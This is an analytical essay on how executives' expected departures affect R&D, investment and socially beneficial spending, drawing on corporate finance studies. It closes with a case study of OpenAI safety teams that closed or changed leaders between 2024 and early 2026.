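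But the American companies did better after the event. Their return on assets rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 6.6%, and their one-year share performance improved by 10 to 14 points. The share performance estimates have a standard error of around 6 points, so the true gain could be small. The companies also paid out an extra 2.45% of assets in dividends and share buybacks, close to the 2.6% they saved by investing less.

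Aktas and colleagues conclude that the chiefs had probably been overinvesting. A chief who expects to stay for ten years may protect a pet project to avoid a fight or embarrassment, and one who expects to leave has less reason to do so. The researchers found no significant increase in accounting tricks, and stock analysts did not lower their forecasts of long-term growth. The published version, *Reductions in CEO career horizons and corporate policies* (2021), reports that the chiefs' pay fell. It also suggests that the better results could come from an "internal tournament", in which deputies compete for a job that may soon be vacant.

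Some of the improvement in profit may be an accounting effect. Cutting R&D by 0.75% of assets adds the same amount to that year's profit before tax, even if the research was excellent. That could account for most of the one-point rise in return on assets. The higher share price is harder to explain this way, but three years is too short to learn whether a cancelled drug would have worked.

### When shareholders gain and others lose

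Even if Aktas and colleagues are right that the cuts were good for shareholders, they could still have been bad for other people, because profits and share prices reflect only the benefits that reach the company.

Suppose a chemical company could spend $10 million developing a less toxic solvent, which would earn the company $6 million and give people living near its plants $30 million in better health. A chief who cancelled the project would leave the company $4 million better off, which would appear as an improvement in a study of share prices, but the company and its neighbors together would lose $26 million.

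Safety research at an AI lab is similar, since most of the harm from a serious accident would fall on people who own no shares in the lab. A lab could cut this research and become more profitable while putting the public at more risk. Evidence on spending of this kind is therefore more relevant than evidence on share prices. *Corporate social responsibility and insider horizon* (2024) links longer horizons among a company's insiders to better social performance.

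### The last years of a contract

Many American chief executives work under fixed-term contracts, and dismissing one early is expensive. John Mack signed a five-year contract with the bank Morgan Stanley in 2005. Assuming his pay stayed the same, dismissing him would have cost the bank more than $182 million in 2006 but only about $45 million in 2009. A chief executive's position therefore becomes less secure each year, on a schedule that the parties set before anyone knew how the company would do.

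Moqi Xu, then at the business school INSEAD, collected 3,717 employment contracts from 2,371 American companies between 1989 and 2008. According to strategy+business' *How CEO Security Affects Investment Strategies*, a summary of the resulting 2011 working paper, investment was 8% lower in the second-to-last year of a contract than in the year before, and fell another 9% in the last year, for a total drop of about 16%. Companies whose chiefs were near the end of a contract were no more profitable than others, so any attempt to lift profits by cutting investment does not seem to have worked.

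Xu also looked at chiefs employed at will, meaning either side can end the arrangement at any time. They invested much less than chiefs with fixed terms, and did so throughout their time in office. The simple model predicts this for someone whose departure rate is high every year. A study like Cazier's would miss this kind of underinvestment.

The comparison between at-will and fixed-term chiefs is weaker than the comparison across the years of one contract. At-will employment was most common in software and fixed terms in banking, and companies that choose one or the other probably differ in ways that Xu's controls for industry, size and risk did not fully capture. *The costs and benefits of long-term CEO contracts* (2011), which uses the same 3,717 contracts, tries to address this problem by using legal differences between states, which affect the length of a chief's contract but should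 have little direct effect on whether a company has good projects. Chiefs with more time left on their contracts still invested more. Those on short contracts made fewer but better acquisitions, and companies were worth about the same whether contracts were short or long.

In a larger study, *CEO Job Security and Risk-Taking*, Cziraki and Xu (2014) found a much smaller effect on investment. They used 3,954 fixed-term contracts, most commonly for three years, and followed the same chief at the same company as the end date approached. Each year closer to the end raised the chance of departure by about 21%. When that chance was one standard deviation higher, capital spending, which averaged 5% of assets, was lower by 0.8 basis points (0.008%) of assets. They also describe this drop as 5% of a standard deviation in capital spending. One of these two figures is probably a mistake, because together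 they imply that capital spending hardly varied. The effect is small by either figure, and they found no effect on profitability or share returns. They did not report a separate estimate for R&D.

Cziraki and Xu found clearer evidence that chiefs took less risk, as measured by how much the share price moved. But boards may match contracts to projects. A board that hires someone to build a factory in four years may offer a four-year contract, and spending and risk would then both fall towards the end whatever the chief was thinking. Cziraki and Xu therefore estimated each company's usual investment cycle from its past spending and added it to the analysis, and the link with risk remained. In a later version, *CEO Turnover and Volatility under Long-Term Employment Contracts* (2019), Cziraki and Groen-Xu (the same Xu) report that the pattern is similar for short and long contracts. They think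 chiefs with more time left are more willing to start long projects with uneven results along the way.

A chief near the end of a contract may be about to leave, but may also be trying to persuade the board to renew it. *The Contract Year Phenomenon in the Corner Office* (Liu and Xuan, 2014) offers a way to separate the two incentives. It compares the year in which a chief's contract came up for renewal with the years on either side, using S&P 500 companies between 2001 and 2010. Its main sample includes only chiefs who won renewal and stayed for at least two more years.

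In the renewal year, these chiefs made their accounts look better. The chance of beating analysts' earnings forecasts by exactly one cent, a common sign of manipulated figures, rose by 7.8 percentage points, against an average of 9%. News of layoffs and downsizing fell by more than 40%. But the chiefs also seem to have chosen acquisitions more carefully, since the stock market's response to their deals was 1.3 percentage points better. Chiefs who manipulated earnings more got longer contracts and higher pay.

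Liu and Xuan then looked at chiefs who were due to leave when their contracts ended. These chiefs made none of the changes in their final contract year, which suggests that the pressure to win renewal had caused the changes, rather than leaving.

This makes Xu's result harder to interpret. If chiefs cut investment to show the board good figures, a short horizon was not the cause, since many of them hoped to still be in the job when the benefits arrived. Testing this would require separating Xu's final-year chiefs who already knew they were leaving from those seeking another term. Liu and Xuan did not look at R&D, so a departing chief might still cut research without manipulating the accounts. But their finding raises the possibility that an executive trying to keep their job is a greater threat to slow projects than one who has already decided to leave.

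By contrast, *CEO Employment Contract Horizon and Financial Reporting Discretion* found that chiefs overstated earnings more in the early part of their first contract than in the later part, because the board was still making up its mind about them. The two findings may be compatible, since a chief who has held the job for eight years could still face a tense renewal. Both suggest that chiefs care most about near-term results when someone is judging them.

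### What new chiefs do with inherited projects

After a chief leaves, the successor decides which projects continue. In *CEO Investment Cycles*, Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2013) followed 5,420 chiefs who took office at 2,991 American companies between 1980 and 2009. They measured the investment rate as capital spending plus acquisitions, divided by the value of the company's property, plant and equipment. The rate was 6 to 8 percentage points lower in a chief's first three years than later. The median rate was 24%, so this was a reduction of a quarter to a third, about as large as the effect of a recession.

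New chiefs also sell assets or close operations more often early in their tenure. 21% of companies did so in the year after a change of chief, compared with 14% by the chief's eighth year. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern when the old chief had died, fallen ill or retired, with the share falling from 27% to 13%, so poor performance that led to both a firing and closures is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

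Pan and colleagues found that the extra closures came from business units that the previous chief had set up and that were in the bottom tenth for profitability. After that chief left, such a unit was about 7 percentage points more likely to be closed or sold in any given year. Units with better results were no more likely to be closed or sold than before. Successors were about a quarter less likely to close the poor performers when the old chief stayed on as chairman of the board, and successors from outside the company closed more of them.

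Pan and colleagues conclude that chiefs find it hard to admit their own mistakes and that their successors do not. They also think the low investment of a chief's early years is closer to what shareholders should want. As chiefs stay longer, they appoint more of the board and spend more on acquisitions, and the stock market reacts worse to their acquisition announcements.

That view is reasonable for a factory or a chain of shops, but less so for long-term research, which may have no sales for years. Pan and colleagues judge a unit by its operating profit relative to its sales. A new chief who uses a similar measure could fail to tell a promising research group from the failures and close them all, especially if the person who understood the group's value has just left. This could happen even if the new chief has no horizon problem.

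These results are also hard to reconcile with Xu's. In Xu's data, chiefs on a five-year contract spent 20% more on capital projects in the first year than in the last, whereas Pan and colleagues found that investment was lowest at the start of a chief's time in office. Part of the explanation may be that chiefs often serve under several contracts, so investment could rise from one contract to the next while dipping near the end of each. Acquisitions also account for much of the rise Pan and colleagues found, but capital spending alone rose with time in office too, so it is still not fully clear what happens during a chief's first contract.

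Either way, the early dip makes it harder to detect a horizon cut by comparing a departing chief with the successor. If the old chief cut spending by 10% before leaving and the new one cut it by another 20%, the old chief's final year would look generous by comparison. Researchers would need to compare that year with the old chief's earlier years, or with the successor's spending after the successor had settled in.

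New chiefs do not always cut spending. *Investor Myopia and CEO Turnover* found that they raised capital spending relative to their industry and kept up R&D and patenting at companies whose shareholders tend to hold stock only briefly, even though the pressure to save money might be expected to be greatest there. The evidence that successors cut R&D is thinner than the evidence that they cut spending on factories and acquisitions, and it comes mainly from the struggling companies in Murphy and Zimmerman's sample.

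## Founders, deputies and spending that protects outsiders

AI labs differ from the companies in the R&D studies in two important ways. Much of the benefit of safety work goes to people who own no part of the lab, and founders or deputies make many of the decisions that a hired chief executive would make elsewhere.

The simple model needs one change to include outsiders. Suppose a fraction a of a project's benefit reaches the company and the rest goes to everyone else. The executive gives each dollar of outsiders' benefit a weight m, between 0 and 1. The executive then counts

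a × [s + (1 − s)k] + (1 − a)m

of the total benefit. The weight m stays the same after an exit, because someone who cares about the public, or expects to suffer along with it, will still do so in another job. The table uses the earlier base case for the chance of leaving, the payoff delay and the retained stake. The values of a and m are illustrative.

| Share of benefit reaching the company (a) | Weight on outsiders (m) | Return needed on $1 if certain to stay | Return needed on $1 in the base case |
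|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | n/a | $1.00 | $1.86 |
| 20% | 0 | $5.00 | $9.30 |
| 20% | 0.5 | $1.67 | $1.97 |

An executive who ignores outsiders' interests will reject most projects that protect outsiders, even with a job for life. Expecting to leave makes the executive reject more of them, but persuading the executive to stay would not solve the problem. For an executive who gives outsiders' interests half weight, an expected exit makes little difference. Spending that protects outsiders should therefore depend less on when executives expect to leave than on how much they care about the public, or on laws and public pressure that make them act as if they did.

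### Social responsibility near retirement

Kang (2016), in *Labor Market Evaluation Versus Legacy Conservation*, found that companies were less committed to social responsibility when their CEOs retired. The effect was weaker if the CEO retired at an older age or stayed on the company's board.

Kang's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of CEO Decision-Making and Corporate Strategy on Corporate Social Performance* (2010), tested the same idea on 583 large American companies between 1993 and 2006. It used ratings from the research firm KLD, which list a company's strengths and concerns in areas such as the environment, product safety and treatment of employees. Kang subtracted the concerns from the strengths.

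On average, retirement lowered the score by only 0.09 points, which could easily be chance. When Kang let the effect vary with the chief's age and with whether the chief stayed on the board, it became statistically significant, with an estimated fall of 0.37 points (the score's standard deviation was 2.7). But that estimate is for a chief retiring at about 57, the average age of all chiefs in the sample. For the average retiree, who was almost 62, the same estimates imply a fall of about 0.2 points. Keeping the chief on the board added back 0.41 points.

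Kang thinks retiring chief executives cut this spending to raise profits, because good profits help them get seats on other companies' boards. Younger retirees have more working years left, which would explain why spending fell more under them. Cuts were not larger when chief executives received more of their pay as bonuses, or smaller when they received more of it as stock. The stock result differs from what Dechow and Sloan found for R&D, possibly because stock gives a chief executive a stake only in the company's part of the benefit, which may be small.

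However, some of the fall could be due to cuts by the successor, who was already in charge in the year after the chief retired. Kang used that year's rating, assuming that it reflected the previous year's spending. Cuts by successors could also explain the board result, since Pan and colleagues found that successors close fewer of the old chief's failing units when the old chief stays on as chairman. It is less clear why successors would cut more after a younger chief retires.

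People who leave AI labs usually resign, often long before retirement age. Kang left resignations out of the main analysis, reasoning that most were probably dismissals that the chief had no time to plan for. A separate test of resignations alone supported none of the predictions, but it covered only 42 chiefs.

*From dawn to dusk* (Cabreros, de la Fuente and Velasco, 2024) studied chief executives of all ages, using environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores for 991 listed European companies from 2007 to 2021. There was no linear link between the scores and the chief executive's age, but a curve fitted better, with scores rising until about age 53 and then falling. The environmental and social scores followed this pattern, with later peaks, but the governance score did not.

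One proposed explanation is that two motives change at different speeds. Young chief executives want a good reputation to advance their careers. As they age, this matters less and they care more about their legacy. Until about 53, concern for legacy grows faster than career concerns fade, but after that career concerns fade faster.

The curve is very shallow. They estimate that a company with a 63-year-old chief executive would score only about a tenth of a point lower, out of ten, than the same company with a 53-year-old one. They also compared different companies without controlling for each one's fixed traits, so Cazier's objection to the early R&D studies applies here.

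In *CEO career horizon and innovation*, Joo, Georgakakis and Sidhu compared two kinds of patent at 105 American oil and gas companies between 2003 and 2017. Patents on reducing pollution from fossil fuels tend to pay off fairly soon and reliably, while renewable energy is a slower and riskier investment. As chief executives approached 70, the balance of patents first moved away from renewable energy and then back towards it. Joo and colleagues attribute the shift back to a wish to leave something of value to society.

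This is probably the closest parallel to the choice between release testing and long-range safety research. It suggests that some people near the end of a career prefer the slower, more ambitious project. But the measure compares renewable energy patents with pollution patents, so it can rise when a company files fewer pollution patents, even if the company does no more work on renewable energy.

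These results are hard to apply to AI labs because they all rely on age or retirement. A 40-year-old research chief who plans to start a company next spring has a very short horizon at the lab but 30 years of career ahead. Concern for legacy may not lead that person to protect the lab's projects, since they could also build a legacy at the new company.

### When executives cannot easily move

In *Managerial Career Concerns and Corporate Environmental Policies*, Kang, Kim and Kim (2024; a different Kang from the one cited above) studied what happens when chief executives find it harder to get another job. They used the inevitable disclosure doctrine, a legal rule that some American state courts have adopted. It lets a court stop someone from joining a competitor if the new job would inevitably involve using the old employer's trade secrets. In the best-known case, a court blocked a PepsiCo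 manager from taking a similar job at Quaker, even though the manager had never signed an agreement not to compete.

State courts adopted the doctrine at different times, and some later rejected it. The judges were ruling on trade secrets, so their decisions should have been unrelated to pollution. Kang and colleagues used data on toxic emissions that plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1994 to 2015. They compared plants whose parent companies were headquartered in states with the doctrine to plants whose parent companies were headquartered elsewhere, over the five years before and after each ruling.

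Comparing each plant with its own past showed a 13.7% rise in emissions, and less strict comparisons showed rises of 25% and 30%. The rise depended on the law where the company had its headquarters, while the law where the plant stood made no significant difference. This suggests that the effect came through executives rather than factory workers.

Emissions rose about 30% at companies that were less profitable than others in their industry, and did not rise at more profitable ones. The increase was also clearer under chief executives with less than about five years in the job, and at companies that spent heavily on R&D, where trade secrets matter most. Companies increased emissions only at plants in states with lax environmental rules. Kang and colleagues list company size among their controls but not each plant's output, so higher production could explain part of the increase.

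Kang and colleagues argue that the doctrine gave chiefs more to lose from being fired, because a fired chief would struggle to find another job. Boards judge chiefs mainly on financial results, so a chief in danger had more reason to save money on pollution control. The horizon problem does not explain this result. The doctrine did not significantly change how often boards fired chiefs, and it made leaving for a rival harder, so chiefs could, if anything, expect to stay longer. That should have made them more willing to pay for cleaner plants. Liu and Xuan's chiefs seem to have been responding to similar pressure, since they improved their accounts when they wanted a contract renewed but not when they were due to leave.

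Rival labs constantly make offers to each other's executives, so many executives should have less to fear from dismissal. That makes it easier for them to defend an unpopular safety project, or to resign if they lose the argument. The result would be fewer safety cuts made out of fear of dismissal and more resignations in protest. But an executive who would forfeit a lot of unvested stock by leaving could still fear dismissal, even with several job offers.

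If losing outside options leads chief executives to pollute more, regaining them should lead them to pollute less. But when Kang and colleagues looked only at courts that rejected the doctrine, they found no significant change. They point out that most rejections came in the late 2000s, when companies were already under more public pressure over the environment. That could explain the result, but it leaves no direct evidence that making it easier for executives to change jobs protects this kind of spending.

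The effect of mobility also depends on what the next employer rewards. *Corporate Social Performance and Managerial Labor Market* (2021) found that departing chief executives were more likely to get another executive job, and to earn more at a new public company, if their old company had performed well socially. Jingoo Kang's explanation, by contrast, assumes that other boards reward high profits. At AI labs, being able to change jobs easily could encourage a head of safety to protect slow research and a head of product to neglect it.

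### Founders

According to Fahlenbrach (2009), founders often see the company as their life's achievement, which gives them a reason beyond their large stakes and secure positions to think further ahead than hired chief executives.

Schuster, Nicolai and Covin (2020) studied S&P 1500 companies from 1992 to 2013 in *Are Founder-Led Firms Less Susceptible to Managerial Myopia?* Founder-led companies were less likely than others to cut R&D to reach the short-term earnings that their past results suggested they should achieve. However, founders may run different kinds of company from hired chief executives, so the result does not show that putting a founder in charge would protect a research budget.

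It also concerns earnings targets, which matter less at a private lab whose investors are paying for growth. The nearest equivalent is probably a revenue target or a rival's new model, and a founder may care about beating a rival at least as much as a hired chief executive would. Most of a lab's R&D goes into making models more capable, so a founder determined to protect R&D might do it by taking compute from safety research.

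In *The career-horizon problem in capital investments*, Silberzahn and Arregle (2019) studied chief executives nearing retirement at non-financial S&P 1500 companies from 1999 to 2010. They start from the view that chief executives avoid capital investment as retirement approaches. Their results support the idea that lone founders' strong identification with the company can weaken this tendency.

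Capital investment at a lab mostly means data centres and chips. A founder's attachment to the company could keep that spending high without helping a small safety team whose work may never earn revenue. That attachment may also be gone by the time the founder leaves, particularly if they have fallen out with the others or are about to start a competitor. Founders who intend to stay are probably the least likely to cut work because its benefits are far off. There is much less evidence about founders who have decided to leave, and almost none about whether founders protect people outside the company.

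### Deputies

Deputies can also influence how far ahead a company plans. *Subordinate Executives Horizon and Firm Policies* draws on a theory in which a chief close to retirement depends on the effort of younger managers. If the chief leaves them no worthwhile company to take over, they have little reason to work hard, and current profits suffer. Even a selfish chief therefore has to invest something in the company's future.

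The study covers S&P 1500 companies from 1994 to 2019 and measures deputies' horizon as the number of years between their average age and 65. When that horizon was one standard deviation longer, or about five and a half years, growth in capital spending was higher by 13.6% of its average. Average growth was only 0.6% of total assets, so the difference was small, at about 0.08% of assets.

The link with capital spending remained when the researchers controlled for each company's fixed traits, but the link with net investment, a broader measure, disappeared. The finance chief's horizon mostly made no difference. The horizon of the highest-paid deputy was linked to growth in capital spending, but not when the researchers added R&D to the measure, so the result is weaker evidence about research budgets than about buildings and equipment.

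Deputies at AI labs may have more bargaining power than deputies at other companies, because a research chief who leaves for a rival can take colleagues along. A lab that wants to keep its best safety researchers may have to fund work they consider worthwhile, even if the chief executive has no interest in it. But researchers who want more compute for the next model have the same leverage, and there are usually more of them.

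Deputies probably have less influence where a founder is in charge. In a sample of more than 2,000 companies, *Do Top Management Teams Matter in Founder-led Firms?* found that the structure of the top team significantly affected performance at companies not run by their founders, but had little or no effect at founder-led ones. In the study of deputies' horizons, the link between a longer horizon and more risk-taking was weaker under powerful chief executives and stronger where more deputies sat on the board. A safety lead with decades of career left but no board seat may therefore do little to make a lab plan for the longer term if its founder wants to move faster.

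## OpenAI safety teams whose leaders left, 2023 to early 2026

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that worked on long-term AI risks, and their leaders all left the company. A fourth team, Preparedness, changed leaders repeatedly but was still running in early 2026.

| Team | Leader's exit | End of the team | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left in May 2024 | May 2024 | Exits first, by days |
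| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage left in October 2024 | October 2024 | Announced together |
| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam left in July 2026 | By February 2026 | Team ended first, by about five months |
| Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry moved to another job at OpenAI in July 2024, as did Joaquin Quiñonero Candela in spring 2025 | Still running in early 2026 | Heads changed, team continued |

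The details don't really support either explanation suggested by the order of events alone, that a successor cut Superalignment after its leaders left or that Mission Alignment's leader resigned in protest.

### The 20% pledge to Superalignment

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever, a cofounder and chief scientist, led it with Leike, who already ran the company's alignment team. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

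The pledge covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it became a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. It also gave no schedule. One person familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the figure, and suggested three possible readings (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The table shows how much compute each reading would have given the team, as a percentage of the compute secured by July 2023.

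| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5% every year | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Most of it in the last year | 1–2% | 1–2% | 1–2% | 14–17% |

The first reading would have cost OpenAI four times as much as either of the others.

About six people told Kahn that the team never received close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and researchers could ask for more in between, but the company's leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their OpenAI shares.

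Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the size of the shortfall in a 2026 New Yorker article, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

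Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how the pledge is read. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, 1% to 2% in the first year was on schedule. Even on the 5% reading, the shortfall may be smaller than it looks, because The New Yorker's figure is a share of all the compute OpenAI had at the time. If that total had doubled since July 2023, 2% of it would equal 4% of the July 2023 total, which the pledge was based on. But Farrow and Marantz also report that when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. She would have had no reason to say that if she had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year.

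The shortage seems to have got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then took him back. Five of Kahn's sources said it worsened after that crisis, while one said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, never returned to work afterwards and had no further part in running the team. According to the sources, he was the only person on the team with enough influence to get it more compute.

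*Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Metz, 2024) reports that Sutskever formally left on May 14, 2024. Leike followed within hours, according to *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024). That Friday, to explain his departure, Leike wrote in a series of posts that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was breaking up the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Fortune (2024) reported that their work would become part of OpenAI's wider research.

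Leike's departure was a protest resignation, because more senior people had already caused the compute shortage and he gave it as a reason for leaving. The board crisis ended Sutskever's role at OpenAI and may also have led to his team's loss of compute, so his exit and the shortage probably had a common cause. Executives closed the team after both men left, but it would be odd to call this a successor cut, because those executives had been in charge all along. OpenAI has not released the quarterly compute budgets that would show how much of the shortage existed before November 2023.

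### Murati, McGrew and the compute budget

A horizon cut is still possible, because two executives involved in the refusals left soon afterwards. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team that OpenAI was declining its requests, according to Kahn's sources, and Murati helped make the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn. Both announced their departures in September 2024, four months after Superalignment closed and fourteen months after the pledge.

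So Murati had some control over the allocation. McGrew may have had some too, or may only have delivered the news. Kahn's sources did not name everyone involved. Altman, who stayed, could presumably have overruled both Murati and McGrew.

The horizon explanation depends on when each of them began to expect to leave, which is not established. Murati may have had other reasons for leaving. She testified in the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI cofounder, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she said that Altman told different people opposite things and at times deceived her. She also often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial staff, according to Fortune (2024). Someone in her position might refuse a request for compute because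 a product needed the chips, and leave a year later for an unrelated reason, such as the chief executive's behavior.

The refusals are also easy to explain without assuming that an executive planned to leave, since most of the benefit of controlling superhuman AI would go to people outside OpenAI. If Murati did think the pledge was unrealistic, she could have thought so whether or not she planned to leave.

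Executives can keep a financial interest in OpenAI after they leave. In May 2026, two years after his departure, Sutskever testified that his stake was worth about $7 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion*, 2026). If Murati and McGrew also kept large stakes, they still had reason to care about OpenAI's value, though not necessarily about its long-term safety work.

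OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, the month after the two executives left. If their short horizons had caused the cuts, one might expect long-term safety work to have recovered after they left. The breakup is fairly weak evidence against that explanation, because the team mainly needed staff rather than compute, and it is unclear how much compute long-range alignment research received after September 2024.

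Many people with no power over compute left in the same period. John Schulman, a cofounder who led alignment work, went to Anthropic in August 2024. Barret Zoph, a senior researcher, announced his exit on the same day as Murati, and Lilian Weng, who led safety work, followed in November. Fortune (2024) reported that only three of the eleven founders remained by late September, and that one of them, president Greg Brockman, was on sabbatical until the end of the year. The horizon problem could explain cuts by one or two of the people who left, but it does not explain why so many left together. Leike and several other former staff described a company-wide shift towards products, which could account for both the exits and the refusals.

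### OpenAI's case for spreading safety staff

OpenAI says it has kept its 20% commitment. In the summer of 2024, five senators wrote to ask whether the company would honour it (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). According to NDTV, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that it would, and Altman then posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

That reading has some support in the original announcement, where OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But it makes the pledge much easier to meet. Company-wide safety work includes testing models before release and blocking dangerous requests, which OpenAI would have to do anyway. OpenAI could then use the full 20% on work that produces results within months, while research on controlling superhuman AI got almost nothing.

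Altman and Brockman roughly described such a shift in their reply to Leike. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, and thought practical experience would help them decide what to do next. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theories of how to make future ones safe. So Leike could be right that OpenAI neglected safety work that takes a long time to produce results, even if Altman was also right that it was spending more on safety overall.

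Moving safety researchers into other teams may also make sense, whatever happens to the budget. Several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping Superalignment separate may have been a mistake from the start, partly because it set the team against everyone else. A researcher who works alongside the people training the next model can influence it directly, and may get better chips than those in the oldest cluster. The Information also reported that the new structure seemed to give Altman more direct power over safety, which worried critics.

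OpenAI's argument is reasonable for work on current models. It is weaker for research that may take years, because someone who joins a team with a release in three months will probably end up working on the release. This can happen even if the team's manager cancels nothing. Outsiders would also find it hard to notice, since a project spread over five teams has no budget or head count of its own.

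Reassigning safety staff did not keep all of them at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety, about 16 remained. He told Fortune (2024) that there was no coordinated walkout and that people were "individually giving up". Kokotajlo had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders, and his numbers are approximate, but a loss of nearly half would be hard to explain if most of the staff had been able to continue their work as before.

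### AGI Readiness

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He led a team working on AGI readiness, by which he meant how well prepared OpenAI and the world were to handle increasingly capable AI, and advised the company's executives and board on the subject. Teams he had led also started OpenAI's external testing programme and produced its first system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

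In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that he was leaving because he had no time for some research he thought important and because the constraints on publishing from inside such a prominent company had become too much. He also wanted to be less biased and to be seen as independent, and he felt he had already told OpenAI's leaders most of what they needed to do. He thought neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, but he still encouraged most people to work there if they could.

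Brundage's stated reasons for leaving include no complaint about his team's resources, so his departure does not look like a protest resignation. People who leave a company often keep their complaints to themselves, and until that summer OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements that put their vested shares at risk if they criticised it. By October the company had promised not to enforce most of those agreements, so Brundage was probably freer to speak than people who left in May, and there is no particular reason to doubt his account.

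In the same post, Brundage announced that the AGI Readiness team was disbanding. Its economists were moving to work under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and its other members were joining various teams. Brundage was working with Achiam to transfer some of its projects to a new team, Mission Alignment. It is unclear whether OpenAI broke up AGI Readiness because Brundage was leaving, or he left more readily because he knew the team had no future. The first explanation would make this close to a successor cut, although Brundage had no successor.

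Brundage himself is very unlikely to have cut long-term safety work because he was leaving. He was leaving to work on AI policy, so his reputation would still depend on the subject, and he was trying to find others to take over the projects.

Rosie Campbell, a member of the team who testified for Musk's side in May 2026, left because OpenAI closed the team. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), a local news site in California, OpenAI told her that it was dissolving the team and that she could look for another job in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted to do. Brundage's case was different, because the closure came at the same time as his exit or just after he decided to leave. A researcher who counted only the exits of team leaders would miss that the closure caused Campbell's exit.

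Campbell testified that the news about AGI Readiness came at the end of 2024, which roughly fits Brundage's post. She also testified that Superalignment was about to close then, but according to news reports from the time, it closed in May.

### Mission Alignment

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on September 25, 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam, a safety researcher who had joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017, led six or seven people. They explained the company's mission to its staff and the public, and helped check that OpenAI's operations were consistent with it.

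By February 2026, OpenAI had disbanded the Mission Alignment team and moved its members elsewhere. Achiam became "chief futurist", a new role in which he studied how AI would change the world. Data Phoenix reported that OpenAI described the team as a support function and its end as part of a routine reorganisation.

Achiam announced in July 2026 that he was leaving too. He gave no specific reason and said he had been thinking about it for a long time, according to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. He also thought people could now pursue OpenAI's mission outside the leading labs. His last day was July 24, according to *OpenAI再失一名元老* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He was due to overlap briefly with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who had joined to run a team called Strategic Futures.

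Achiam left five months after his team closed, which fits a protest resignation. But he took the new job, testified on OpenAI's behalf in the Musk trial that spring, and did not blame the closure when he left. 吕 writes that the move also took away his power to review products before launch, which would make a protest more plausible, but gives no source.

The timing would also fit a horizon cut if Achiam already expected in February to leave, as he may have, given how long he had been thinking about it. But there is no sign that he decided to end the team, and it is hard to see what he would have gained by doing so. It seems most likely that he lost his team in a reorganisation and found the new job less of a reason to stay. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes many people leaving OpenAI that summer as it prepared to go public, so his exit may have had little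 to do with his old team.

Closing Mission Alignment may not have ended much long-term safety work. Most of what the team did was closer to communication than to research, and OpenAI says its former members do similar work in their new teams. However, some of AGI Readiness's projects were supposed to move to Mission Alignment. Any that did have lost their team twice in sixteen months, and it is not known whether anyone still works on them.

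### Preparedness

The Preparedness team tests whether OpenAI's models could help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Because it tests models before release, most of its work becomes useful within months. The horizon problem should therefore threaten it much less than it threatened Superalignment, and its work did continue through several changes of leadership.

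Mądry, an MIT professor, set up the team in late 2023. In July 2024, OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning. The company called this a bigger role, but a person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new role seemed much less prominent. A former senior employee found the change alarming and told the AI newsletter Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

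Candela took over Preparedness, then stepped down in spring 2025 to become what he called an "intern" on a healthcare team. OpenAI told Obsolete that it had put safety decisions under a committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, the Safety Advisory Group, and that several teams now shared the preparedness work. In December 2025, it advertised for a new head of Preparedness at a base salary of up to $555,000 (Fortune, 2025). Altman announced on February 3, 2026 that the job had gone to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic (Tang, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*). The post seems to have been empty for about ten months.

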